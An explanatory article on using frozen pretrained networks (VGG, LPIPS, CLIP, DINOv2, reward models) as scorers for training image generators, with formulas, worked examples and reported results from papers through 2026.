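# Frozen pretrained networks as training evaluators, from perceptual losses to CLIP feedback

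## What a frozen evaluator is and how its score reaches the trained model

A frozen evaluator is a trained neural network used to help train another. It takes the other network's output, such as an image, and returns a score. The training procedure then updates the other network to improve the score, while the evaluator stays unchanged. The first frozen evaluators were image classifiers. Later ones include CLIP (a pair of networks that measures how well an image fits a text), reward models fitted to human preferences, and vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Researchers have used frozen evaluators to train image generators, captioning models and agents.

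### The set-up

Call the trained model G and its weights θ; the weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. G turns random noise z and usually a text prompt c into an output x = G(z, c). The frozen evaluator is φ. For each x it computes φ(x), a long list of numbers called features or an embedding, in which images with similar content tend to lie close together. A formula turns φ(x) into a single score s, sometimes with the help of the prompt or a target image. By convention a higher s is better, and a loss (a quantity to minimise) is simply −s. Training looks for the θ that makes the average score as high as possible:

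J(θ) = E[ s(G(z, c), c) ]

where E stands for the average over prompts and noise.

Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016) gave an early, clear example in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*. Their φ was VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and their G redrew photographs in the style of a painting or enlarged low-resolution ones. They reasoned that a classifier has already learned to encode the perceptual and semantic information that a good loss should measure, so G doesn't have to learn it from scratch.

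"Frozen" describes the weights of φ and nothing else. The optimiser, the routine that changes weights after each batch, works on θ and never touches φ. But φ remains a differentiable function. Software can work backwards through its layers to find how s would change if any pixel of x changed slightly, and then carry on into G to find how that pixel depends on θ. The chain rule multiplies the two:

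∂s/∂θ = ∂s/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The frozen network supplies the factor ∂s/∂x, which amounts to a suggested correction for every pixel. Stop-gradient, unlike freezing, blocks this flow by treating a quantity as a constant. The pseudocode in Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, uses both. Gradients for the current batch of images pass through a frozen φ into G, while features stored from earlier batches enter the calculation as constants.

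### Two routes from the score to the weights

Much of the work on frozen evaluators uses them to train diffusion models. Developers mix noise of known strength into clean images and train the network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little at each of T steps until a finished image, x₀, remains. The same weights θ act at every step, so an image generated in 50 steps depends on θ through all 50. Flow-matching models work in a closely related way.

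The gradient route applies the chain rule to this whole process. DRaFT, the version in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), passes the gradient of the score back through φ, then through the denoising steps, and into a small set of added weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from every step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so DRaFT stores only each step's input and recomputes the rest. Going back through all 50 steps also made the gradients explode in some runs. Training went better when the backward pass covered only the last few steps, and covering only the final step gave the best reward for the amount of computation used. *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that gradient-based methods usually shorten the backward pass in some such way to save computation and memory.

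The score-only route needs just the value of s. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a random choice whose probability the model can state exactly. Their method, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps behind high-scoring images more likely. This is a policy gradient:

∇J = E[ s(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

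∇ log p_θ is the change to θ that would make a step already taken more probable, and s scales that change. The update does not use the derivative of s. Developers usually rescale the scores first. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, rescales them to zero mean and unit variance. If four images score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the rescaled values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update then makes the last image more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

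This route needs only a number from the evaluator, so almost any function that returns one can be used. Black and colleagues used the file size of the image after JPEG compression. They also had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the score. In their experiments, DDPO did better than a simpler score-only method that fine-tunes the model on its own images and gives more weight to those with high scores.

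When both routes are available, the gradient route is much faster. On an aesthetic predictor that rates images from 1 to 10, Clark and colleagues found DRaFT more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. A policy gradient uses one number per image, whereas ∂s/∂x holds a value for every pixel, and they argue that reinforcement learning discards this information. But the comparison measures only how fast the score rises, and in the same experiments the models eventually produced near-identical high-scoring images. The slower route is useful because some scores have no usable derivative. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives physical simulations as an example. To use the gradient route with a simulator, a developer must first collect data and train a differentiable stand-in, even though the simulator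 already provides an accurate score.

### CLIP and the cosine score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. One network turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length, 512 numbers in one common version. Contrastive training takes a batch of N matching pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N combinations. It adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other N − 1 captions, and each caption's embedding is more similar to that of its own image than to those of the other images.

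Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose an image has the embedding (3, 4) and a caption has the embedding (4, 3), both of length 5. The sum is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For a second caption with the embedding (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

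*CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) reports CLIP cosines from roughly zero to 0.4, with no negative values. This narrow range can still separate captions well because CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, at most 100, before comparing them. If an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a wrong one, multiplying by 100 makes the gap 5, and the odds in favour of the right caption are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Since the training objective only compares pairs within a batch, a cosine of 0.30 has no fixed meaning on its own.

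The CLIP score uses this cosine to measure caption quality. Hessel and colleagues defined it as 2.5 × max(cos, 0), with CLIP's weights held fixed. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the range towards 1, and many papers leave it out. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains that this is why published scores cluster around 0.75 in some papers and 0.3 in others.

The score needs no human-written captions for comparison, and a single consumer graphics card could process about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute. It also agreed with people better than older measures did. Its rank correlation with 17,000 expert ratings of captions was 0.512, compared with 0.449 for SPICE, which used four or five human captions per image. A harder test replaced one noun in a correct caption with a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time, where guessing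 would give 50%. That accuracy is good for a measuring tool, but it also means that a model trained on the score would get a signal favouring the false caption in about one such case in eight.

### Uses that leave the weights unchanged

Several famous results with CLIP involve no training of G at all. The score acts on something other than θ.

The evaluator's gradient can be used to adjust an input instead of a network's weights. DOODL, a method that Clark and colleagues contrast with their own, uses it to adjust the starting noise, so the search begins again for every prompt. Some of the 2021 projects that steered image generators with CLIP searched in the same way for a latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator produces an image. Earlier, Gatys and colleagues made style-transfer images by adjusting the pixels directly. Johnson and colleagues trained a network that made similar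 images about a thousand times faster, because the optimisation was done once, during training.

The score can also steer sampling. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP guidance, which nudges the image at each denoising step to raise its similarity to the prompt. They had to train a CLIP on noisy images because the ordinary CLIP's training data contains nothing like half-finished images. DRaFT avoids this problem by scoring only finished images. Human raters preferred the results of classifier-free guidance to those of CLIP guidance. Classifier-free guidance needs no evaluator and exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt.

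The simplest use of a frozen evaluator is to generate many images and keep the one it scores highest. When Nichol and colleagues compared their model with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier text-to-image model, they generated 256 DALL-E images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP ranked highest.

In all these cases, an error in φ harms only the image being produced, and the generator works as well as before once φ is removed. When φ is used for training, the error changes θ and affects every later output, even if φ is never run again.

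### Why freeze the evaluator

The most obvious reason to use a frozen evaluator is that it saves computation. Somebody else has already trained φ, and anything that depends only on φ and the data needs computing only once. Yang and colleagues, for instance, extracted statistics from real photographs in advance, then trained without any real images. A ready-made evaluator can also replace human labelling, which is why the DDPO experiments used LLaVA. Finally, φ gives the same image the same score throughout training, so a rising average means that G has changed. That change may not be an improvement, because φ learns nothing from the new kinds of image that G comes to produce.

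Generative adversarial networks (GANs) make the opposite choice. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real, and the two networks train in alternation, D to tell real from generated and G to make D fail:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator D has to keep pace with the generator G. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if G trains for too long without an update to D, G may map many different noise inputs to the same output and lose its variety. A frozen evaluator is never updated. It usually starts from much broader training than a discriminator does, which may delay this loss of variety, but nothing in the set-up prevents it.

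Knowledge distillation also uses a fixed, pretrained network, but to provide outputs for another model to copy. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small student network to reproduce the probabilities that a large teacher network assigned to the same inputs. On handwritten digits, the student made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained with the teacher, which itself made 67. The teacher performs the same task as the student, whereas a frozen evaluator scores outputs that it often could not produce itself, as when VGG-16, an image classifier, is used to score generated images.

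The distinction has become less sharp with on-policy distillation of language models, where the fixed teacher is a frozen evaluator. The student writes a text, and the teacher scores every token (a word or piece of a word) by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that the resulting update has the form of a policy gradient, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses the method as the optimisation of a reward derived from the teacher.

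### The KL penalty

On-policy distillation minimises a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[ log p(x) − log q(x) ], averaged over outputs x drawn from p

The same quantity can limit how far training on a score moves a model from its starting point. Let p be the output distribution of the trained model and q that of the model before this training. The developer maximises E[s] − β · KL(p ‖ q), where a larger β penalises drift more heavily. Suppose 1 in 100 of the original model's images was a watercolour, and the trained model produces only watercolours, drawn from the same distribution as the original's. The divergence is ln 100, about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the change increases the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.46.

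The example also shows a weakness in the penalty. It would be infinite for an output that the original model could never produce, but it was only 4.6 for giving up 99% of the original range. *Muted Distillation* describes the same asymmetry between student and teacher, where the student is penalized for putting probability where the teacher has none, but not for dropping kinds of output.

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* clips each update so that the model stays close to its most recent version. It also mixes the original diffusion loss into the objective to counter over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

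### FID, a score for a whole set of images

The scores above apply to one output at a time. The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of images, and it is the standard check on image generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They passed real images through a frozen classifier, Inception-v3, and took the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features at its last pooling layer. They did the same with 50,000 generated images to obtain μ′ and Σ′. Then

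FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2√(ΣΣ′))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and √ is the matrix square root. Lower is better. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The first part registers a shift in the typical image, and the second a range that is too narrow or too wide.

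FID rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces. But a lower FID does not necessarily mean better individual pictures. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) examines a case in which extra denoising steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a preference-based reward model, but worsened their FID against COCO photographs. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along one direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The generated images had become simpler, while COCO contains many cluttered scenes. FID therefore measures how closely generated images resemble a particular reference set, as represented by one classifier's features.

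Every term in the formula is differentiable, so FID can also serve as a training loss. But a reliable estimate requires tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in a training batch. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the statistics over a long run of recent images and sent gradients through only the latest batch of about a thousand. The same formula works with features from other networks, such as CLIP.

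What an evaluator needs besides the output limits the tasks it can train:

| Evaluator | Takes in | Returns | Needs a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, used for a perceptual loss | An output image and a target image | A distance between their features | Yes, one for each output |
| CLIP | An image and a text | A cosine similarity | No, only a text |
| Preference reward model | An image, usually with its prompt | One number | No |
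| Vision-language model | An image and a question | Words, which a further step can turn into a number | No |
| Inception-v3, used for FID | A large set of generated images | One distance for the whole set | A set of real images, not matched one to one |
| Teacher language model | Text written by the student | A probability for each token | No |

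## Perceptual losses in feature space

The simplest way to score an output image against a target is to compare them pixel by pixel. For example, a target of black and white stripes might have four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1. If one model outputs flat grey, 0.5 everywhere, each pixel is wrong by 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. If another model outputs the same stripes shifted by one pixel, 1, 0, 1, 0, each pixel is wrong by 1 and the mean squared error is 1. The grey output therefore scores better than the shifted stripes, although the stripes look far more like the target.

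In training, this ranking produces blur. A model that enlarges a small photograph often has too little information to place fine detail exactly. If the stripes and their shifted version are equally likely, a model that always outputs one of them has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average error is 0.5, while a model that outputs grey has an error of 0.25 every time. The average of the plausible targets always has the lowest expected squared error, and averaging many sharp images gives a blurred one.

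Comparing features instead of pixels can reverse the ranking. One such feature is contrast, the absolute difference between each pixel and the next. The target and the shifted stripes both have contrasts 1, 1, 1, while the grey has 0, 0, 0. The mean squared error in contrast is therefore 0 for the shifted stripes and 1 for the grey.

But that 0 is also a problem, because it means the feature is the same for both stripe patterns. Training on contrast alone would not push a model to put the dark pixels in the right places or get the brightness right, since 5, 6, 5, 6 would also have zero error. A difference between outputs that does not change the evaluator's score is called a blind spot. Adding the pixel error back removes this one, because the target is then the only output with zero error. The shifted stripes (1 + 0 = 1) still have a lower error than the grey (0.25 + 1 = 1.25).

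A perceptual loss applies the same idea with thousands of features that a frozen network has already learned.

### Content and style in VGG features

The feature reconstruction loss that Johnson and colleagues used compares an output x with a target y at one layer j of VGG-16. The layer turns each image into a grid of H × W positions with C numbers, called channels, at each position. The loss subtracts one grid from the other, squares the differences and averages them:

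L_feat = ‖φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(y)‖² / (C·H·W)

Which differences between images the loss penalises depends on the layer used. Images found by matching a photograph's features at an early layer were almost indistinguishable from the photograph. Those found by matching features at deeper layers kept its content and layout but not its colour, texture or exact shapes.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had already found a use for discarding information in this way. Their style loss, from 2015, removes position on purpose, so that an image can take on a painting's colours and textures without copying its composition. For each pair of channels c and c′, it multiplies the two activations at every position and averages the products:

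G_cc′(x) = (1 / C·H·W) · Σ over positions of φⱼ(x)_c · φⱼ(x)_c′

These averages form the Gram matrix. If one channel responds to red and another to vertical edges, their entry is large when red vertical edges are common anywhere in the image. Rearranging the positions leaves every entry unchanged. The style loss is the sum of squared differences between the Gram matrices of the output and the painting:

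L_style = ‖G(x) − G(y)‖²

Gatys and colleagues repainted a photograph in the style of a painting by adjusting the image directly to minimise a weighted sum of two losses, L_feat against the photograph and L_style against the painting. Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels and trained one network per painting to minimise the sum, using about 80,000 photographs. The trained network reached in a single pass a loss that direct optimisation needed 50 to 100 iterations to reach.

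The repainted images also showed what VGG-16 had learned to recognise. In a beach scene the people stayed recognisable but the background was badly warped, and in another picture a cat's face stayed clear but its body did not. Johnson and colleagues suggest that VGG-16's features respond selectively to people and animals because its training photographs contained them, and that the new network therefore learned to preserve them. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the loss, which penalises only changes that alter VGG-16's features.

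The experiment on enlarging photographs isolates the effect of the loss better, because it compares two networks with the same design and training data that differ only in the loss. The feature loss gave sharper edges and finer details, such as individual eyelashes. It also left a faint cross-hatch pattern, visible under magnification, that the pixel loss did not produce. The feature-trained network scored lower on PSNR, the usual measure of accuracy, but this is to be expected because PSNR is a rescaled pixel error and the other network was trained to minimize pixel error.

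### LPIPS and human judgements

Loss functions based on VGG soon became common, but nobody had measured on a large scale how well they agreed with human perception. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements to measure this agreement. In their main test, a person saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and warping, as well as the output of programs for tasks such as enlarging or colourising images.

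They also fitted a new distance to these judgements, called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It works in four steps:

1. Run both images through a frozen classifier and record the activations at several layers, five in the case of VGG.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Subtract the two lists, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
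4. Average over positions, then add the layers together.

As a formula, with a and b for the activations of the two images and a hat for the division in step 2:

d = Σ over layers l of (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (âₗ − b̂ₗ)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Suppose that at one position the output has the values (3, 4) and the target has (4, 3). Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with both weights at 1 the result is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second channel has a weight of 0, the result is 0.04. Doubling the output's values to (6, 8) would change nothing, because step 2 removes the difference.

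Zhang and colleagues found the weights by training a small network to predict people's choices from the two distances. They used the prediction error to adjust the 1,472 weights w for VGG, while keeping VGG itself frozen. They kept the weights at zero or above so that a bigger difference in a channel could never make two images count as more alike. In the version built on another classifier, AlexNet, about half the weights ended at exactly zero, so differences in those channels add nothing to the distance.

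The table shows the percentage of human judgements that each distance agreed with. Guessing would give 50. People reach only 73.9 because they disagree with each other. For example, if four in five people choose the same patch, two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| Distance | All tests | Output of real programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 63.2 | 60.3 |
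| SSIM, a traditional similarity formula | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| VGG, all channels weighted equally | 67.0 | 62.6 |
| VGG with learned weights (LPIPS) | 69.2 | 64.1 |
| AlexNet with learned weights (LPIPS) | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| Another person | 73.9 | 69.5 |

The second column is the fairer test of the learned weights, because the first includes the kinds of distortion the weights were fitted to. Even there, the VGG version of LPIPS closes about 40% of the gap between pixel error and human agreement. The random network does little better than pixel error, so the advantage comes mostly from training, not from the network's structure. The training doesn't need labels, since networks trained without them, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, agreed with people about as often as the classifiers did.

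Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on the human judgements, instead of only the channel weights. For VGG, agreement rose from 79.4% to 81.4% on the familiar distortions but slipped from 64.1% to 64.0% on the output of real programs. For AlexNet, agreement on the output of real programs fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. Features learned for a broader task carried over to new kinds of image slightly better than features fitted directly to human choices, which is an argument for leaving the evaluator frozen. But the tests did not include images designed to exploit the metric.

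### LPIPS inside latent diffusion

Developers then began using LPIPS to build latent diffusion models, the standard design for high-resolution image generators. They first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. They then freeze the autoencoder and train a diffusion model to generate latents.

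The perceptual loss is used in the first stage, where, according to *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), it plays a key role in training the autoencoder, often together with an adversarial loss from a discriminator. The decoder outputs an image that VGG can process, so LPIPS can compare it with the original. An autoencoder has to discard some information, and LPIPS penalizes losing structure that VGG's features capture more than losing exact pixel values.

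In the second stage, the diffusion model usually trains with ordinary squared error on latents. This stage does not use VGG directly, but VGG has already influenced which details the latents keep and how the decoder renders them. The diffusion model can only produce images that the decoder can render, so errors from the first stage limit every image it generates.

### The return to pixels in 2026

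Generators that work directly on pixels avoid this limit, but for years they lagged behind latent models. JiT, a design that Tianhong Li and Kaiming He introduced in 2025, contributed much to their revival. A training input is x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where x is a real image, ε is noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean image). Many earlier models predicted the noise or the difference x − ε, but JiT predicts the clean image itself. Every training step therefore produces an estimate x̂, which a frozen image network can compare with x.

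*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* uses perceptual losses to train Pixel MeanFlow, a generator that turns noise into an image in one step. With squared error alone, a small version trained on ImageNet reached an FID of 9.56. Adding LPIPS lowered this to 5.62, and adding a similar loss based on ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, lowered it to 3.53. Such gains may overstate the improvement in the images, because VGG and the Inception network behind FID were both trained on ImageNet's labels.

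Ma, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *PixelGen*, combined two frozen evaluators in a generator that takes many steps. LPIPS covers local texture. For overall structure they used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and gives each one an embedding f_p, and the loss averages one minus the cosine similarity over all patches:

L_P-DINO = average over patches p of [ 1 − cos( f_p(x̂), f_p(x) ) ]

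In their analysis, the baseline had an FID of 23.67, LPIPS lowered it to 10.00, and the DINOv2 loss lowered it further to 7.46. The baseline already used a frozen evaluator, because it included REPA, a loss that pulls the generator's internal features towards those of DINOv2.

In the comparison with other models, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Recall (the share of real images that have a similar generated one) fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

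*PixelGen* claims in its full title that pixel diffusion now beats latent diffusion. It reports an FID of 5.11 after 80 passes through the training data, compared with 5.90 after 800 passes for a latent model with REPA. But *DiffusionBench* (2026) trained PixelGen and two other pixel models in a shared framework and found that pixel models typically had a higher (worse) FID than latent ones after 80 passes. *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026), however, reports an FID of 2.22 for a newer pixel model after 320 passes. The benefit of perceptual losses over pixel error alone is much better supported than any general ranking of pixel and latent models.

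Photoroom, a photo-editing company, has also released an open-source pixel model trained with LPIPS and DINOv2 losses. It reports that a pixel loss alone was not enough to produce coherent images.

FID can miss defects in the finest detail. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues (2026) found that images from models built like JiT contain much less fine-scale variation than real photographs. They froze one such generator and added a small module, trained with perceptual and adversarial losses, to correct its output. This shortfall shrank from 6.63 to 1.29 decibels, while the FID stayed at 1.81. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) also restored fine detail in pixel models, using a discriminator built on frozen DINOv2 features.

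### Why developers switch the loss off at high noise

Ma and colleagues apply their perceptual losses only in the least noisy 70% of the schedule. Pixel MeanFlow also sets a limit, which in most experiments excludes inputs that are more than 80% noise. *SeeClear* (2026), a method for estimating the depth of transparent objects, applies LPIPS only in the least noisy 30% of the schedule.

The stripes help explain why. When the input is almost pure noise, it doesn't show which of the two patterns lies underneath, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is grey. Grey is also the right estimate for a sampler that takes many steps. The sampler moves a little way from the noise towards the average of the plausible images, then makes a new estimate, and one pattern gradually emerges. Once little noise remains, only one pattern is possible, and the average is itself sharp.

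A perceptual loss gives grey a large penalty even at the start, which pushes the model to commit to a particular image before the input contains enough information to determine one. If it favours the same kind of image each time, other kinds become rare. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that applying the losses at high noise lowered recall. Switching them off at high noise restored some of the variety and left FID and precision almost unchanged. The reason given in *SeeClear* is that at high noise the model's estimate is too far from the clean image, so the perceptual loss would interfere with learning to remove noise.

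### Perceptual Flow Matching

The same pressure can be useful when the sampler takes only a few steps, because the sampler then has little chance to turn an early blur into a sharp image. *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is based on this idea. The method decodes an existing latent model's estimate into an image and replaces the usual squared error entirely with a distance between features from a frozen network. The stated objective covers all noise levels. The paper describes this as a change from "mean-seeking" to "mode-seeking", meaning that the model moves from the average of the plausible images towards one of them.

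To measure how strongly a feature space penalises blur, they take two real images a and b and their average m, and compute

R = 2 · d(m, a) / d(b, a)

where d is the distance between features. In plain pixel space, m lies exactly halfway between a and b, so R = 1. A value above 1 means that the blurred average is further from a than the halfway point would be.

For the stripes, the pixel distance from the grey to the target is 1 and the distance between the two patterns is 2, so R = 2 · 1/2 = 1. With the contrast feature, the distance between the patterns is 0, so R is infinite. A high R is therefore not by itself a sign of a good evaluator, because it can occur when the features penalise blur or when they fail to distinguish a from b.

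For photographs of faces, Zhao and colleagues used the average of 100 similar faces as the blurred image. R was 1.59 in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, the model they went on to train, and between 1.90 and 2.03 in the feature spaces of five pretrained networks. They say the ranking by R closely matches the quality of the trained generators. ConvNeXt did have the highest R and give the best results, but VGG gave worse results than DINO despite a slightly higher R. VGG also ranked last of the four pretrained networks compared on HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences.

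The control with a random network is more convincing because it tests whether any complicated transformation of the image is enough to prevent blur. Zhao and colleagues trained the generator with features from a vision transformer with random weights, and the images came out blurry. They scored −9.49 on HPSv3, compared with 5.06 for VGG and 10.17 for ConvNeXt. Similarly, in a small experiment with points on a spiral, features from an untrained network left the generated points near the centre of the data when the sampler took few steps, while features from a trained network put them close to the spiral. As in the LPIPS tests, most of the benefit depended on what the network had learned.

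The results also depended on which DINOv2 layers the loss used. Early layers, whose features are still close to pixels, gave blurry outputs. The deepest layers tended to make the outputs collapse to a few fixed forms, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss over several layers.

After 1,000 training steps, the modified Stable Diffusion 3 produced images in 8 steps with an HPSv3 score of 11.42, higher than the original model's 10.90 with 50 steps. Its FID was worse, 33.93 against 28.26. The training may have made images more appealing but less varied, though we can't tell from these scores because FID combines realism and variety.

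### A comparison of losses on one dataset

These studies use different generators, datasets and measures, so their evaluators are hard to compare. Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*. They trained the same text-to-image generator, a version of JiT with 1.1 billion parameters, from scratch with nine different losses on GPIC, a public collection of 100 million captioned images. Besides LPIPS and DINOv2, they tested SigLIP 2, a network trained on images and text, and their own encoder, LILIE.

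The Fréchet distance in the table uses the FID formula with DINOv2 features instead of Inception's, so its values are not comparable with the FIDs above. (GPIC's rules exclude losses based on DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, partly because DINOv2 also does the grading.)

| Training loss | Fréchet distance, one pass through the data | Precision | Recall | Fréchet distance, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 66.84 | 0.940 | 0.825 | 49.20 |
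| Pixel + DINOv2 | 47.88 | 0.951 | 0.864 | 38.29 |
| Pixel + LPIPS | 48.65 | 0.950 | 0.858 | 39.35 |
| Pixel + SigLIP 2 | 52.55 | 0.956 | 0.847 | 40.27 |
| Pixel + LILIE | 53.01 | 0.947 | 0.857 | 40.18 |
| LILIE alone | 55.78 | 0.947 | 0.855 | not reported |
| LPIPS alone | 158.45 | 0.922 | 0.651 | not reported |
| DINOv2 alone | 3124.01 | 0.987 | 0.000 | not reported |
| SigLIP 2 alone | 3161.15 | 0.952 | 0.000 | not reported |

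Every feature loss improved the generator when Agarwal and colleagues added it to the pixel loss. Adding LPIPS helped about as much as doubling the training. One pass with pixel loss and LPIPS gave 48.65, and two passes with pixel loss alone gave 49.20. Recall also rose, unlike in *PixelGen*. The improvements were much larger than the variation between three repeated runs of the pixel model, which was less than two points.

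Without the pixel loss, LPIPS more than doubled the distance, and DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 failed completely. Their generated images still lay close to real ones in DINOv2's feature space, which kept precision high, but recall was zero because practically no real image had a generated one near it.

The stripes may appear because many different images can have nearly the same features, and a loss based only on features does not favour the natural-looking one. SigLIP 2's training rewarded it for capturing content and captions, so differences that matter little for those can almost disappear from its features. This can happen even though the features contain as many numbers as the image. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, and SigLIP 2 returns 256 lists of 768 numbers for it, which is also 196,608.

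Generating an image in many steps could make the problem worse. The pixels of each estimate x̂ become part of the next input, including any errors that the features do not capture. After a few steps, the generator's inputs may be unlike any it was trained on.

Removing the pixel loss was not the only change in the experiment, however. For DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, the combined runs used cosine similarity, a small weight and no feature loss at high noise, while the runs with features alone used squared distance, a weight of 1 and all noise levels. Without a pixel loss, the feature loss had to cover high noise for the model to learn anything about very noisy inputs, but Ma and colleagues had found it harmful there. The LPIPS run, which kept the same distance measure and changed only the weight and the noise limit, failed much less badly.

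Zhao and colleagues trained successfully with a feature loss alone, but under easier conditions. Their generator could already produce good images, the training was short, and a frozen decoder turned every estimate into an image. These conditions probably kept the output close to natural images without a pixel loss.

### An encoder that discards nothing

Agarwal and colleagues designed LILIE to lose no information. It turns an image into a set of features of the same size, and the process can be reversed exactly. The encoder goes through the image in patches, scaling and shifting the values in each by amounts it computes from the earlier patches. The first patch passes through unchanged, so one can start there, recompute the amounts for each later patch in turn, and reverse the changes.

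Being reversible does not make features useful, since the pixels themselves would qualify. The useful part comes from how LILIE is trained:

1. The encoder turns an image into features, and a rescaling step fixes their overall size.
2. The procedure adds random noise to the features.
3. A small vision-language model tries to write the image's caption from the noisy features.
4. The error in the caption updates the encoder and some added weights in the language model.

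The encoder has to make differences that matter for the caption large enough to survive the noise, and the rescaling prevents it from doing so by enlarging everything. After training, Agarwal and colleagues discarded the language model, froze the encoder and used the squared distance between LILIE features as a loss.

LILIE alone reached 55.78 and was the only feature loss in the comparison to beat the pixel loss without being combined with it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to reversibility, because an output that exactly matches the target's LILIE features must also match its pixels. That reasoning is correct when the loss reaches zero. At high noise the loss cannot reach zero, because many targets are possible, and the best output is then the image whose LILIE features equal the average of the targets' features. This image is generally not the average of the targets' pixels, so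 the two losses still train the generator towards different estimates.

Two controls show that a reversible encoder is not enough. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the encoder without noise, it was just as reversible, but the generator failed. The generator's distance was 1502 with this encoder's loss alone and between 1832 and 2165 with the encoder and pixel losses combined, compared with 115 for the pixel loss alone in the same test. A lossless encoder can still stretch some differences enormously and shrink others almost to nothing, which may explain the failure.

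The other control replaced the captions with random words. With a 700-million-parameter generator, the distance was 82.06, slightly worse than the 80.24 from the pixel loss, while real captions gave 65.86. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the captions.

The experiments support using informative captions and some noise, though the amount of noise needed careful tuning. Doubling it from the best setting made the combined loss perform worse than the pixel loss alone, at 124 or more against 115. The claim that reversibility allows LILIE to work alone remains an inference, because LILIE also differs from DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and VGG in size, training data and objective. A direct test would use the same captions and noise to train an encoder that can discard information.

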